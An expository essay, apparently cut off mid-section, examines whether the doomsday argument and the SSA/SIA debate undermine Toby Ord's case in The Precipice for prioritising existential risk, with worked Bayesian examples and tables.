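# Does the doomsday argument undercut Toby Ord's case for reducing existential risk?

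## Ord's long future and the doomsday argument against it

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues that protecting humanity from existential risk should be "a central priority of our time". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of any other permanent destruction of humanity's potential, such as an irreversible collapse of civilisation. A large part of his case is that humanity's future could be so much longer and more populous than its past that its loss would be enormous, even beyond the deaths of the people alive at the time.

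The doomsday argument uses probabilistic reasoning to cast doubt on such a future. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised it and the philosopher John Leslie developed it. It starts from birth rank, a person's place in the order in which all humans are born. Our birth ranks are extraordinarily early if many trillions of people are still to come, but ordinary if humanity dies out fairly soon. Carter and Leslie treat this difference as evidence that fewer humans will ever be born. Their argument uses only the number of people born so far and a rule for reasoning from it, so it needs no facts about weapons or diseases and identifies no new danger.

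### How long humanity could last

*Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old. Ord compares this with the fossil record, in which mammalian species typically survive for around a million years, and remarks that if a million years were an eighty-year life, humanity would now be sixteen. He does not take the mammalian average as a limit, since humans can protect themselves from dangers that wipe out other species. The Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years, long enough for "trillions of human lives". Ord knows of no fundamental obstacle to settling planets around other stars, and the Milky Way has more than 100 billion stars, some of which will last for trillions of years. He presents these futures of different sizes as possibilities, without attaching probabilities to them. The doomsday argument needs such probabilities, so any worked example has to supply its own.

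Ord thinks the obstacle is humanity's power to destroy itself, which he dates from the first atomic bomb. His best guess is that existential risk was about one in a hundred in the twentieth century and is around one in six in the present one, though he says such estimates cannot be precise. In an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he attributed about ten percentage points of the present-century risk to artificial intelligence.

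At a risk of one in six per century, humanity would have a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries. Ord therefore expects the present period, which he calls the Precipice, to end within a handful of centuries, either in catastrophe or because people bring the risk down. The astronomer Carl Sagan had called it a time of perils, and philosophers now use that phrase for the claim that existential risk is high today and will fall to a very low level if we survive the next few centuries. Ord's hopes for the long run depend on this claim being true.

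He has some evidence for part of it. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries of asteroids, volcanoes and natural disease, which would have been almost impossible if those dangers had carried even a 1% risk per century. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he suggests that total natural risk cannot be much above one in 10,000 per century. A species facing only that risk would last about a million years on average. To last a billion years, people would also have to reduce the natural risks, which is one reason Ord wants more technology rather than less. The track record doesn't show that the risks we create ourselves are low, but Ord thinks humanity will probably overcome them.

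### Which of Ord's grounds need a vast future

Of Ord's reasons for reducing existential risk, the loss of everything that would otherwise have followed depends most plainly on the future being vast. Ord endorses longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. *Against Longtermism* (2022), a critical blog post, quotes his description of the view, in which "our own generation is but one page in a much longer story". In the Oxford doctoral thesis *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith (2022) divides the usual argument for longtermism into an empirical claim, that we can improve the lives of a very large number of future people, in expectation, and a moral claim, that this fact should direct our attention to the long-term future. The doomsday argument is an objection only to the empirical claim.

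Several of Ord's other reasons for reducing existential risk would hold even if humanity had only a few more centuries left. A sudden extinction would kill billions of people, perhaps everyone alive, which would already make it the worst event in history. Earlier generations also began projects that no single generation could finish, and they handed down knowledge and institutions that Ord thinks people alive today may have a duty to pass on. In a passage quoted in Goodreads' *The Precipice Quotes*, he writes that neglecting existential risk might wrong "not only the people of the future, but the people of the past". He also argues that humanity as a whole can have virtues and vices, and that a species that gambles with its survival lacks prudence and patience.

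Two further considerations depend only partly on how many people are still to come. Ord suggests that if humanity is alone in the universe, its survival has cosmic significance, because nobody else could come to understand the universe or look after the other life in it. That depends more on what humans do than on how many of them there are, though a species with five centuries left would do less of it. The same is true of the loss of humanity's potential. A future of modest size could still include the end of extreme poverty and malaria, but not the settlement of the galaxy.

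Ord argues that disagreements about the value of future people do not much affect the case for reducing existential risk. Some theories in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist and how many, give no weight to bringing extra people into existence. *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*, a forum post, accepts Ord's conclusion but finds one part of his reasoning shaky. The duties to present and past people also matter here, because they do not depend on how many people are still to come.

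Ord lays out the long future in the introduction and chapter 1, and the main text of neither raises the doomsday argument. Carlsmith says more generally that objections of this type "do not appear prominently" in the book. This does not show that Ord was unaware of the problem, because he moved many technical qualifications into endnotes and appendices, and Carlsmith also cites a 2021 paper by Olson and Ord on related questions.

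### The argument of Carter and Leslie

Carter conceived the doomsday argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it, according to *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to the scientific literature on the far future. Leslie, who had heard rumours of it, published it in 1989. Others reached similar conclusions independently, including the physicist Richard Gott, whose 1993 version does not use prior probabilities. Carter later argued in *Anthropic principle in cosmology* that if comparable individuals within our civilisation deserve comparable weight, we are unlikely to have been born exceptionally early in its history, so a much larger number of people is unlikely to follow.

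Leslie (1999) argues in *Risking human extinction* that our position in human history would be fairly ordinary if extinction came soon, since roughly ten per cent of all humans so far are alive now. If humankind colonised the galaxy, however, we could easily be among the earliest 0.001 per cent.

An analogy with urns shows why this might count as evidence. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who examines the doomsday argument at length and eventually rejects it, gives a version in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book on anthropic reasoning. One urn holds ten balls and another holds a million, each numbered from 1 up. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a ball from it at random and gets number 7. The chance of drawing that ball was one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one. Since the urns were equally likely at the start, the odds are now 100,000 to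 1 that this is the small urn, a probability of 99.999%. If the urns represent two possible human histories and the balls represent people, a low birth rank favours the history with fewer people.

The urn case involved a random draw, but nobody drew us from a store of humans, so the argument needs a principle that lets us reason as if somebody had. Leslie's was that, lacking evidence to the contrary, one should regard one's position as "fairly typical rather than highly untypical". Bostrom's more exact version, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), is that one should reason as if one were a random sample from all the observers in some set, called one's reference class. For now, we can take that class to be all humans who will ever live.

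Under SSA, if N people ever live, a random sample from them is equally likely to have any of the N birth ranks, so the probability of each is 1/N, as *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) also states. Carlsmith's formal statement gives the same result. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis (its probability before the evidence in question) by the fraction of the reference class that shares your evidence, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Exactly one human has any particular birth rank, so the fraction is 1/N.

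Treating birth rank as evidence seems odd, since people do not start out ignorant of when they live and then find out. Bostrom explains that the argument offers no new information, but requires our present beliefs to agree with what we ought to have believed had we known everything relevant except our birth rank. With the urn, this kind of ignorance is easy to imagine, because a minute might pass between drawing the ball and looking at it. Bostrom could not find a satisfactory equivalent for birth rank, and he regards this as an unresolved problem for anyone who does not already find the urn analogy convincing.

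### A worked example

Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, uses two hypotheses that also appear in Bostrom's chapter. In the short history 200 billion humans are ever born, and in the long history 200 trillion. The example below is an illustration that considers only these two possibilities. It gives the short history a prior probability of 1/6, borrowed from Ord, and the long one 5/6.

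Ord's one in six is only a loose match for the short history. It covers unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction, and people might go on being born for a very long time after a collapse or under a dystopia. It also refers to one century, and the short history could last longer than that. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people have been born so far, which leaves 83 billion births to come in the short history. A steady population of 12 billion living for eighty years each, a scenario Bostrom considers, would have 150 million births a year and would reach that number in about 550 years.

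Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability, that is, the probability after taking the evidence into account. The calculation has three steps.

1. Find the likelihood of our birth rank under each hypothesis. It is 1 in 200 billion for the short history and 1 in 200 trillion for the long one, so the short history makes our rank 1,000 times more probable.
2. Multiply each prior by its likelihood. The prior odds were 1 to 5 for short against long. Multiplying by 1,000 turns them into 1,000 to 5, or 200 to 1.
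3. Convert the odds back into probabilities. The short history now has a probability of 200/201, about 99.5%, and the long history 1/201, about 0.5%.

The expected total number of births, which is each total weighted by its probability, falls from about 167 trillion to 1.19 trillion.

Our exact birth rank doesn't affect the calculation, as long as it is below 200 billion and therefore possible under both hypotheses. This helps because the number of past births is uncertain. Olum and Bostrom use 60 billion, while the usual figure today is 117 billion, and Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* includes an author's opinion that even 117 billion seems far too small. Replacing 60 billion with 117 billion doesn't change the 99.5% and only reduces the number of births remaining in the short history.

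The choice of prior matters more, though less than one might expect. Bostrom gives the short history a prior of 5% and gets a posterior of about 98%. Olum points out that the short history becomes nearly certain unless its prior is around one in a thousand or lower. Bostrom also reports Leslie's warning that the argument only shifts probabilities, so someone with overwhelming prior confidence in a long future could remain fairly confident afterwards. Ord's estimate of one in six is far too high to allow that.

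Even so, the posterior expectation is about 1.08 trillion births still to come, some nine times as many as there have been so far. Anyone who reasons by expected numbers therefore still has a good deal to protect. More than nine-tenths of that expectation comes from the 1-in-201 chance that the history is long after all.

### Why a larger future stops helping

Positing a longer future does little to counter the doomsday argument. Olum's 200 trillion births would take only about 1.3 million years at 150 million a year, not far from the lifetime of a typical mammalian species, and Ord considers much larger futures. In ordinary expected-value reasoning, a larger possible future can make up for a smaller probability of reaching it. It can't here because, as Carlsmith notes, the strength of the doomsday update is proportional to the size of the future, so positing more people does little to raise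 the expected population.

The table keeps the short history at 200 billion births with a prior of 1/6 and varies only the size of the long history.

| Births in the long history | Expected total before the update | Posterior probability of the long history | Expected total after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 33% | 0.80 trillion |
| 20 trillion | 16.7 trillion | 4.8% | 1.14 trillion |
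| 200 trillion | 167 trillion | 0.5% | 1.19 trillion |
| 200 quadrillion | 167 quadrillion | 0.0005% | just under 1.2 trillion |

The last row corresponds to a little over a billion years at the same birth rate, roughly how long Ord expects the Earth to remain habitable. Its long history is a thousand times as large as the one in the row above, but the expected total after the update is less than one per cent higher.

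The algebra behind this is short. Write p(N) for the prior probability that N people will ever live, counting only totals at least as large as the number already born. SSA multiplies each p(N) by 1/N. To make the results sum to one, divide them by their total, which is the prior average of 1/N, written E[1/N]. The posterior probability of N is therefore p(N)/N divided by E[1/N]. Now multiply each posterior probability by N to find its contribution to the expected total. The N cancels, leaving p(N) divided by E[1/N], and since the values of p(N) sum to one, the whole sum is

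posterior expected total = 1 / E[1/N].

This quantity is the harmonic mean of the prior. A harmonic mean depends mainly on the smallest values, unlike an ordinary average, which depends mainly on the largest. In the example, the short history alone contributes (1/6) ÷ 200 billion to E[1/N], which is 1 divided by 1.2 trillion. The long history adds a positive amount that shrinks as that history gets larger, so the posterior expected total stays below 1.2 trillion however large the long history is.

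The ceiling also applies when the prior is spread over more than two totals, provided at least one-sixth of it lies on totals of 200 billion or fewer. A prior probability p on totals no greater than M limits the posterior expectation to at most M/p. Halving the probability of a short history therefore doubles the ceiling, and that probability would have to be very small to allow anything like the numbers in the first column. This is a more serious problem for Ord than the 99.5% figure, which depends on the particular pair of histories, because the ceiling is kept low by a substantial chance of an early end, and his own account of the danger supplies that chance.

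*The Noonday Argument* (2021), a critical paper on this style of reasoning, observes that the doomsday argument applies huge Bayes factors against any long future. A Bayes factor is the ratio by which evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses, and in the example it is 1,000. Few scientific observations shift the odds that far, and here the evidence is a count of births. A small population, or one whose members lived for thousands of years, could last for a very long time without a large total number of births, and the argument as it stands gives no reason to doubt such a future. It applies only to futures that are both long and populous, including Ord's future of trillions of people.

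Given a prior like Ord's, those trillions stay near their original probability only if we reject the likelihood of 1/N or offset it. Some critics offset it by treating a person's existence as evidence for a large population. Others reject it because they deny that we may treat ourselves as random members of the human race.

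## The reply that existing at all favours large populations

Some critics offset the likelihood of 1/N by arguing that your existence should raise your confidence in large populations, because if more people ever live, there were more ways for you to be among them. More precisely, the self-indication assumption (SIA) is that, given that you exist, you should favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they contain. A history with a thousand times as many people gets a thousand times the weight, before you consider when you were born.

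Dennis Dieks, a philosopher of physics, first made this reply in 1992. Kopf, Krtous and Page showed two years later that it exactly cancels the doomsday argument, and Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock seem to have discovered the same thing independently in 1999. Bostrom and Ćirković (2003) give this history in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, where they reject both the self-indication assumption (SIA) and the doomsday argument. They were replying to Olum, whom they credit with advancing the debate because he tried to answer the objections to SIA as well as pointing out the cancellation.

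### The cancellation

In the worked example, the prior odds were 1 to 5 for the short history against the long one. SIA multiplies each history's prior by its population. The long history has a thousand times as many people, so the odds become 1 to 5,000, and its probability rises to 99.98%. Updating on your birth rank then divides each history's weight by the same population, which returns the odds to 1 to 5 and the probabilities to 1/6 and 5/6.

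The same happens with any prior, since p(N) × N × 1/N equals p(N). The expected total also returns to about 167 trillion births, and the ceiling of 1.2 trillion no longer applies. Olum concludes that we should estimate the chance of an early end from the dangers themselves, as we ordinarily would.

Carlsmith prefers a version of SIA that doesn't produce the 99.98% figure as an intermediate step. He counts only the people who share all of your evidence, including your memories and experiences. Each history contains exactly one such person, so the two histories get equal weight and the prior doesn't change. He thinks this is more attractive than adding one enormous shift to balance another. It also avoids having to decide which observers belong in the reference class.

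### Whether existing is evidence

Olum defends SIA with a thought experiment that Leslie and Bostrom had also used. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom start from even odds and conclude that the probability of heads is 99%. Olum starts with a 99% probability of tails, because tails produces a hundred times as many people, and returns to even odds after taking the room number into account.

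The right answer depends on how you came to be in a room. Suppose an experimenter picks the ten or the thousand subjects at random from a large pool of people in waiting rooms. Being picked is then evidence for tails, and Olum's answer is correct. If the experimenter had promised to include you however the coin landed, being picked would be no evidence about the coin, and the answer of 99% for heads would be correct. Olum argues that creation resembles the random draw, because everyone in every room can then reason in the same way. The experimenter could promise inclusion to at most ten people, since only ten are included after heads, so after tails the other 990 would have to reason differently. To apply the promise case to your own creation, you would have to believe that God was bound to create you but not most of the others.

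He also points to a strange jump in the rival view. Suppose tails produces ten billion people and heads produces fewer. If heads produces nobody, your existence proves that the coin landed tails. On Olum's view, the probability of heads falls smoothly towards zero as the number of people it would produce shrinks, whereas on the rival view it stays at one half as long as heads would produce at least one person, then drops to zero when heads would produce none.

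The weak point in this reply is its picture of a pool of possible people waiting to be selected for existence. Nobody waited in such a pool before being born, and Carlsmith, who favours SIA, admits that the picture relies on suspect metaphysics. He bases his case for SIA on the results it gives in particular examples rather than on an explanation of why it should be true.

Ćirković (2001), in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, finds the arguments for SIA flawed or inconclusive and calls the assumption ad hoc. Olum had objected that without SIA the probability of a disaster depends on its consequences for later population. Ćirković replies that this confuses physical chances with degrees of belief, and that only degrees of belief are at issue. Olum also found it odd that our prospects should depend on observers in regions that can never affect us. Ćirković answers that if we leave those observers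 out, SIA favours universes without an event horizon (a boundary beyond which nothing can ever reach us), because a horizon reduces the number of observers we may count. But astronomers have had good evidence since 1998 that our universe has one. A supporter of SIA can avoid that result by counting the observers beyond the horizon. Ćirković's replies therefore weaken the case for SIA without showing that it is false.

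Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, argues that only the self-indication assumption (SIA) can block the doomsday argument. He imagines an Adam who doesn't know that he is the first human, and who gives equal probability to there being one human or ten billion. Adam then learns that he is the first. This was certain if there is only one human and had a one in ten billion chance otherwise, so he should now be almost sure that he will have no descendants. Adam can avoid this conclusion only if he initially favoured the larger population by a factor of ten billion, which is the weighting SIA prescribes. He also can't refuse to treat an early rank as evidence. A late rank would have proved that the population is large, so an early rank must count against a large population. Otherwise, learning his rank could only ever raise his confidence in a large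 population.

Adelstein's argument assumes that Adam could have turned out to be any of the ten billion, which critics of random sampling deny. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, goes further, arguing that we are never rationally required to hold particular degrees of belief about purely self-locating questions, roughly those about which observer one is. If she is right, neither SIA nor the 1/N likelihood it was meant to cancel is rationally required.

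### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a thought experiment set in 2100, when physicists have narrowed their search for a theory of everything to two candidates. Both say the universe is finite, but T1 says it contains a trillion trillion observers and T2 says it contains a trillion trillion trillion. Theoretical considerations favour neither, and a simple experiment will soon settle the matter. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells the physicists not to bother, because T2 is already about a trillion times more likely than T1. He doesn't know his birth rank among all observers in the cosmos, so he can't use it to cancel the shift towards T2. Bostrom and Ćirković regard this as "something close to a reductio".

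Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the two theories were equally probable beforehand. But he suggests that they might not be, and that perhaps we should consider a theory less likely in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes. He gives the analogy of a stranger who asks you for a dollar today and promises you ten tomorrow. You would refuse, even if the stranger promised ten million, so your confidence in the promise must fall at least as fast as the promised payment grows.

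Bostrom and Ćirković are not persuaded, because scientists value simplicity in a theory's assumptions, not in the amount of matter it implies, and cosmologists are willing to believe in an enormous or infinite universe. In their second story, the two theories agree about the size of the universe but one has a trillion times as many observers per unit of space, so a discount for size does not favour either theory. The philosopher bets $10,000 against the physicists' $1,000 on the theory with more observers, and loses. The experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of misleading them, but he started at a trillion to one in favour of his theory, so he still favours it by a million to one and bets again.

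A discount for the number of observers would deal with the second story, but it would also undo the reply to the doomsday argument. If we divide each prior by its population, SIA only restores the original figure, and birth rank then divides that by the population again. Olum needs a discount that applies to theories of the cosmos but not to forecasts of humanity's future, and he gives no reason for treating the two differently.

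Carlsmith grants that the result is bad but thinks we should consider accepting it. One of his reasons is that SSA leads to similar overconfidence. Suppose the Earth is at the centre of a finite sphere of space that is far larger on T2 than on T1, and all the additional observers can tell they are not at the centre. SIA then favours neither theory, because the same number of people share our evidence on both. A philosopher who accepts SSA and counts all observers in the reference class becomes nearly certain of T1 and tells the physicists to cancel their experiment. The doomsday argument has the same structure. Adelstein adds that such a philosopher would have to dismiss good archaeological evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric humans, because if those humans had existed, we would have been born surprisingly late.

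Carlsmith also doubts that any attractive theory could avoid the result. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking. Carlsmith holds that on waking she should give heads a probability of one third, since tails involves more wakings. But if two wakings should move her a little towards tails, a vast number should move her almost all the way. The presumptuous philosopher reasons the same way about the cosmos. Carlsmith adds that nobody should be certain of SIA, so a sensible supporter would be less stubborn than the philosopher.

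The comparison with SSA removes a reason for preferring SSA to SIA, but it gives no reason to accept either to those who reject both, as Bostrom and Ćirković do. Adelstein therefore tries to show that the philosopher's reasoning is sound. He imagines an immense number of eggs, of which either all hatch into people or only a few million do. Someone who hatches has strong evidence that all of them did. This is clearly right if the people spent a few seconds in their eggs thinking about their chances, and Adelstein says those seconds cannot matter. A critic can answer that they do, because someone who was already thinking in the egg learns something by hatching, whereas we could never have wondered beforehand whether we would exist.

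### Whether birth rank adds anything

In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen offers a different account of what is wrong with the doomsday argument, which also helps with the presumptuous philosopher. He builds on Bradley Monton's observation that the shift towards small populations doesn't require knowing one's birth rank. Learning that one has any given property produces the shift if the same number of people would have that property whether the total population is small or large, because those people would be a smaller share of the larger population.

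Mogensen chooses the property of being here now, at a place and time that exactly one person occupies under either hypothesis. The presumptuous philosopher at least knows that he has this property. By SSA, he was a trillion times less likely to be the person at that spot if T2 is true. This cancels the factor of a trillion by which SIA favoured T2, so he should let the experiment go ahead. Monton holds that the doomsday argument can work without a birth rank. Bostrom and Ćirković disagree, but do not give their reasons.

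This rescue seems to revive the doomsday argument. If "I am here now" already accounts for the boost from SIA, nothing remains to cancel the effect of learning one's birth rank. Mogensen replies that the rank has no further effect because, in general, someone who knows a fact learns nothing from another fact that it entails. For example, a witness's report that a mugger wore a blue jumper entails that the mugger either wore a blue jumper or was a green elephant, so anyone who has heard the report learns nothing from the second statement.

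In the worked example, the people who exist only in the long history all come after the first 200 billion. A person whose place and time are occupied in both histories must therefore be among the first 200 billion. That is true of everyone in the short history but only one person in a thousand in the long history, so being such a person favours the short history by 1,000 to 1. Learning that your rank is about 117 billion leaves that ratio unchanged, because the rank bears on the question only by placing you among the first 200 billion, which you already knew.

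This assumes, as Mogensen says explicitly, that we learn where we are before we learn our birth rank. If the order were reversed, the rank would produce the shift and the location would add nothing, though the final probabilities would be the same. It also assumes we know that our place is occupied on both hypotheses and that any additional people come later. The presumptuous philosopher doesn't know that the additional people come later, since T2's extra observers could be anywhere, so he would learn something from his cosmic birth rank. Finally, "I am here now" has to count as evidence, although nobody could find it to be false. Mogensen answers that you were bound to be somewhere, but you might not have been at this particular place.

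Mogensen shows that birth rank is redundant given the evidence "I am here now", but SIA is still needed to cancel that evidence. Somebody who accepts SSA and rejects SIA will get the factor of 1,000 from it and arrive at 99.5% for the short history without considering birth rank. Mogensen then defends another doomsday argument, based on how important our generation is, which he thinks SIA cannot also cancel.

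### A danger that SIA brings back

Even if SIA defeats the doomsday argument, it does not fully restore Ord's picture of the future, because it also affects what we should believe about other civilisations. We see no sign that any have spread across space, so at least one step between lifeless matter and large-scale settlement must be very hard. The economist Robin Hanson called this obstacle the great filter. It could lie behind us, if complex life hardly ever evolves, or ahead of us, if civilisations like ours nearly always destroy themselves.

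The researcher Katja Grace argued in 2010 that SIA places the Great Filter ahead of us. Consider two hypotheses on which one planet in ten million produces a civilisation that spreads. On the first, one planet in a million reaches our stage, and one in ten of those civilisations spreads. On the second, one planet in ten reaches our stage, and one in a million of those civilisations spreads. The sky looks equally empty on both, but the second has 100,000 times as many civilisations at our stage, so SIA raises its odds by that factor. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, applying SIA lowers our own chance of spreading from about 5% to about one in 500,000.

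Ord has worked on this problem. In *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, published the same year as *The Precipice*, Olson (2020) thanks him for asking how SIA would change some earlier conclusions. The two then wrote *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021), which models a universe where civilisations at the human stage arise at random. A fraction q of them expand from galaxy to galaxy in every direction at speed v, measured as a fraction of the speed of light, and no new civilisation can arise in the space they fill. The rate at which human-stage civilisations appear, γ, is so uncertain that Olson and Ord treat every order of magnitude across a huge range as equally likely.

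SIA then weights each combination of γ, q and v by the number of civilisations that would find themselves where we are, at our stage and in empty space. That number is proportional to γ multiplied by the fraction of space still empty, which is e^(−γqv³s), where s is a constant that depends on the history of the universe. The prior for γ contributes a factor of 1/γ, which cancels the γ in front. Adding up the exponential over all values of γ leaves a quantity proportional to 1/(qv³). The prior for each of the other two unknowns therefore changes as follows:

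P(q) becomes P(q)/q, and P(v) becomes P(v)/v³,

each rescaled to sum to one. Low values of q and v gain because they leave more room for civilisations like ours. If you were evenly divided between a top speed of 0.1 and one of 0.9, you would now be 99.9% confident in the lower speed.

The change to q is smaller but more worrying. Suppose you think there is a five-in-six chance that 90% of civilisations like ours go on to expand, and a one-in-six chance that only 1% do. You would put our own chance of expanding at about 75% before the update and under 6% after it. The new estimate is the harmonic mean of the prior, like the expected total of births under the doomsday argument, so a modest probability of a bad outcome again dominates it. Unlike the doomsday argument, however, this update depends on how many civilisations expand and how fast, not on how many people live in them afterwards. A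 larger population for the survivors therefore still raises the expected total in proportion, without a ceiling.

A civilisation could fail to expand for harmless reasons, such as a lack of interest, but Olson and Ord show that this possibility is little reassurance. If q is the product of several independent probabilities, such as those of surviving until the technology exists and then choosing to use it, each of them shifts downward in the same way. Every independent risk that all civilisations face therefore becomes more likely to be serious, although a danger peculiar to humans would not be affected.

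Astronomers could reverse part of the update. If a perfect survey of the sky found no expanding civilisations, the estimate of v would return exactly to where it started. The update made low speeds probable in combination with high values of γ, which imply many visible civilisations, so an empty sky would count against that combination. An imperfect survey would reverse the shift only partly, and Olson and Ord leave open how much of it existing observations have already reversed. No survey result would change the estimate of q. That estimate would recover only if we began to expand, which, they remark, would be too late to guide us.

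They do propose an indirect test. The same reasoning that lowers q also predicts that fast spacecraft will be surprisingly hard to build. If engineers found that near-light speeds were practical, this would count against that prediction and therefore against the one about survival.

Adelstein accepts that SIA favours a late filter, and says this may be bad news but is not a reason to reject SIA. He also doubts that SIA makes doom likely, partly because it supports an infinite universe, with infinitely many people whether the filter was early or late.

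### Simulations and infinite worlds

Carlsmith adds that SIA plausibly favours the hypothesis that we are in a simulation, since a powerful civilisation could create enormous numbers of simulated people with experiences like ours. He also says that a simulation would be less likely to contain the vast human future Ord has in mind, because simulating one would take a great deal of computing power.

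SIA also seems to lead to certainty that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many people with exactly our evidence. It favours an infinite population with even a small prior probability over any finite one, however large. Carlsmith finds this overconfident. SIA also cannot compare one infinite universe with another, because it gives both infinite weight. He still prefers SIA to SSA, which has its own problems with infinite populations, but he is unsure how to apply SIA to the real world. Adelstein's answer to Grace relies on the same infinity, which creates a problem for the reply to the doomsday argument, because multiplying by a population and then dividing by it restores the original odds only when the population is finite.

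## Whether we are a random sample, and from which group

SIA offsets the likelihood of 1/N, but it has implications that many philosophers refuse to accept. Other critics dispute the likelihood itself, because it depends on a reference class that SSA doesn't specify. This report has so far used all humans who will ever live, but that is only one option.

### How the class changes the answer

Suppose the class contains only the first 200 billion humans. Both histories include all of them, so our birth rank has a likelihood of 1 in 200 billion either way, and the probability of the short history stays at its prior of 1/6. If the class contains every human, that probability rises to 99.5%. More generally, if the class contains the first 200 billion humans and a fraction f of the people who live only in the long history, our rank favours the short history by a factor of 1 + 999f.

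| Share of the later people in the class | Factor favouring the short history | Posterior probability of the short history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 29% |
| 1% | 11 | 69% |
| 10% | 101 | 95% |
| All | 1,000 | 99.5% |

Leaving out early people matters too, and excluding the first 100 billion humans roughly doubles the factor. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom takes this to an extreme with a class of everyone born on the same day as you or later. You would be among the very first members, so you should expect the end very soon, whatever day you were born. Leslie thought we could choose the class to suit the question as long as we adjusted the prior, since the prior chance of humanity dying out in the week of your birth is tiny. Bostrom replies that no prior can correct for the choice of class. Someone who gives a 25% probability to extinction before 2100 could treat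 themselves as a random human, or as a random human who knows that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA. The two choices give different posteriors from the same prior.

Widening the reference class can weaken the argument. *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, the next chapter of Bostrom's book, adds extraterrestrials to the class. Suppose you know of a million civilisations with 200 billion members each and a million with 200 trillion, but not which kind ours is. The large civilisations contain a thousand times as many observers, so a random observer is 1,000 times as likely to be in a large one as in a small one. That cancels the effect of your early birth rank, much as SIA does. The cancellation requires knowing what proportion of civilisations are small. If we merely suspect that aliens exist, the argument instead gives us reason to think that small civilisations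 are more common than we had supposed.

### Successors who are not like us

Ord's future might contain beings whose beliefs and concerns are very different from ours and whose minds don't run on human brains. If they fall outside our reference class, the argument predicts only that few more observers of our own kind will live, which is compatible with a vast successor population. The short history could end in about 550 years because humans had turned into something else. This is still a bold forecast, since the change would have to happen before the total number of humans who have ever lived becomes vastly larger than it is now.

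Ord's case does count such successors. In *The Precipice* he asks readers to take "humanity" as including any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to, so a future in which they flourished could fulfil our potential. We can consistently value beings while leaving them out of the reference class, because the class is used to work out what our evidence supports, not who matters.

But this escape covers only part of the future Ord describes. He also considers humans staying on Earth for a billion years, and the more those people resemble us, the harder it is to exclude them from the reference class. Bostrom concedes in *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the last chapter of his book, that the doomsday argument is stronger against huge numbers of people in states like ours than against huge numbers of descendants in any form. Leslie thought the choice of class mattered little for the next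 few centuries, because he expected them to be heavily populated and to offer little chance of moving human thought into machines. Bostrom answered that many people who had studied the question expected machines with human-level thought by the middle of this century.

### Sampling moments instead of people

In *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom applies random sampling to observer-moments, which are brief stretches of an observer's life, instead of whole observers. On his view, you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all those in its reference class. A man with amnesia who spends two hours in one room and one hour in another should therefore be two-thirds confident, at any time, that he is in the first. Switching to observer-moments affects the doomsday argument because different moments, even in one person's life, can have different reference classes.

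Bostrom imagines a machine that tosses a fair coin. On tails it creates one person, who has a black beard. On heads it also creates a second person, who has a white beard. Everyone spends an hour in the dark and then an hour in the light, where they can see their beards. You see that yours is black. If we count one observer-moment per person per hour and put them all in a single class, half of them match your present one after tails but only a quarter do after heads. The probability of heads therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3, a shift towards the smaller population like the one in the doomsday argument. If instead people who know their beard colour do not share a class with people in the dark, or with people who know they have the other colour, your present moment is the only member of its class however the coin landed, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

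One might object that you should have worked out the probabilities in the dark and then updated on seeing your beard. Bostrom answers that you also lost the information that you were currently in the dark when the lights came on, so your later evidence is not just your earlier evidence plus the colour of your beard. He concludes that separate classes are permissible but does not claim that they are required.

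The reference class cannot be arbitrarily narrow. The universe may be so large that somebody makes each possible observation, if only by hallucinating. If the class held only moments that you could not tell apart from your own, our measurements would then give no more support to a theory on which almost everybody gets our results than to one on which only deluded observers do. To test such theories, we need a class that includes some people whose experiences differ from ours. Bostrom suspects that some room for personal judgement will remain between that minimum and a class of everyone, so he judges arguments by how little they depend on the choice. The arguments from cosmology reach much the same conclusions for any reasonable class, but the doomsday argument needs a very inclusive one, which we are "under no rational obligation" to adopt.

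In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen sets Bostrom's objection aside because anyone who learns from frequencies has to place the case at hand in some class, and often struggles to justify the choice. He offers this as a brief reason, not a refutation. It does show that the doomsday argument is not unusual in needing a class. But Bostrom's objection is that the answer varies widely among the classes a reasonable person could choose. An insurer who is unsure whether to group drivers by age or by town can check which grouping better predicted past claims, but we have no record of other humanities against which to check our choice of class.

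Carlsmith, who is more critical of SSA than Bostrom is, objects that its defenders have not explained what reference classes are, and that choosing them carefully does not save the principle. Bostrom's own test cases are relevant to the second objection.

### A plan, a random digit and a doom device

Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, imagines a world government called UN++ that always carries out its decisions. In 2100, astronomers expect a series of gamma-ray bursts, each 90% likely, that would damage human settlements. UN++ resolves that after any burst it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans ever born by a large factor.

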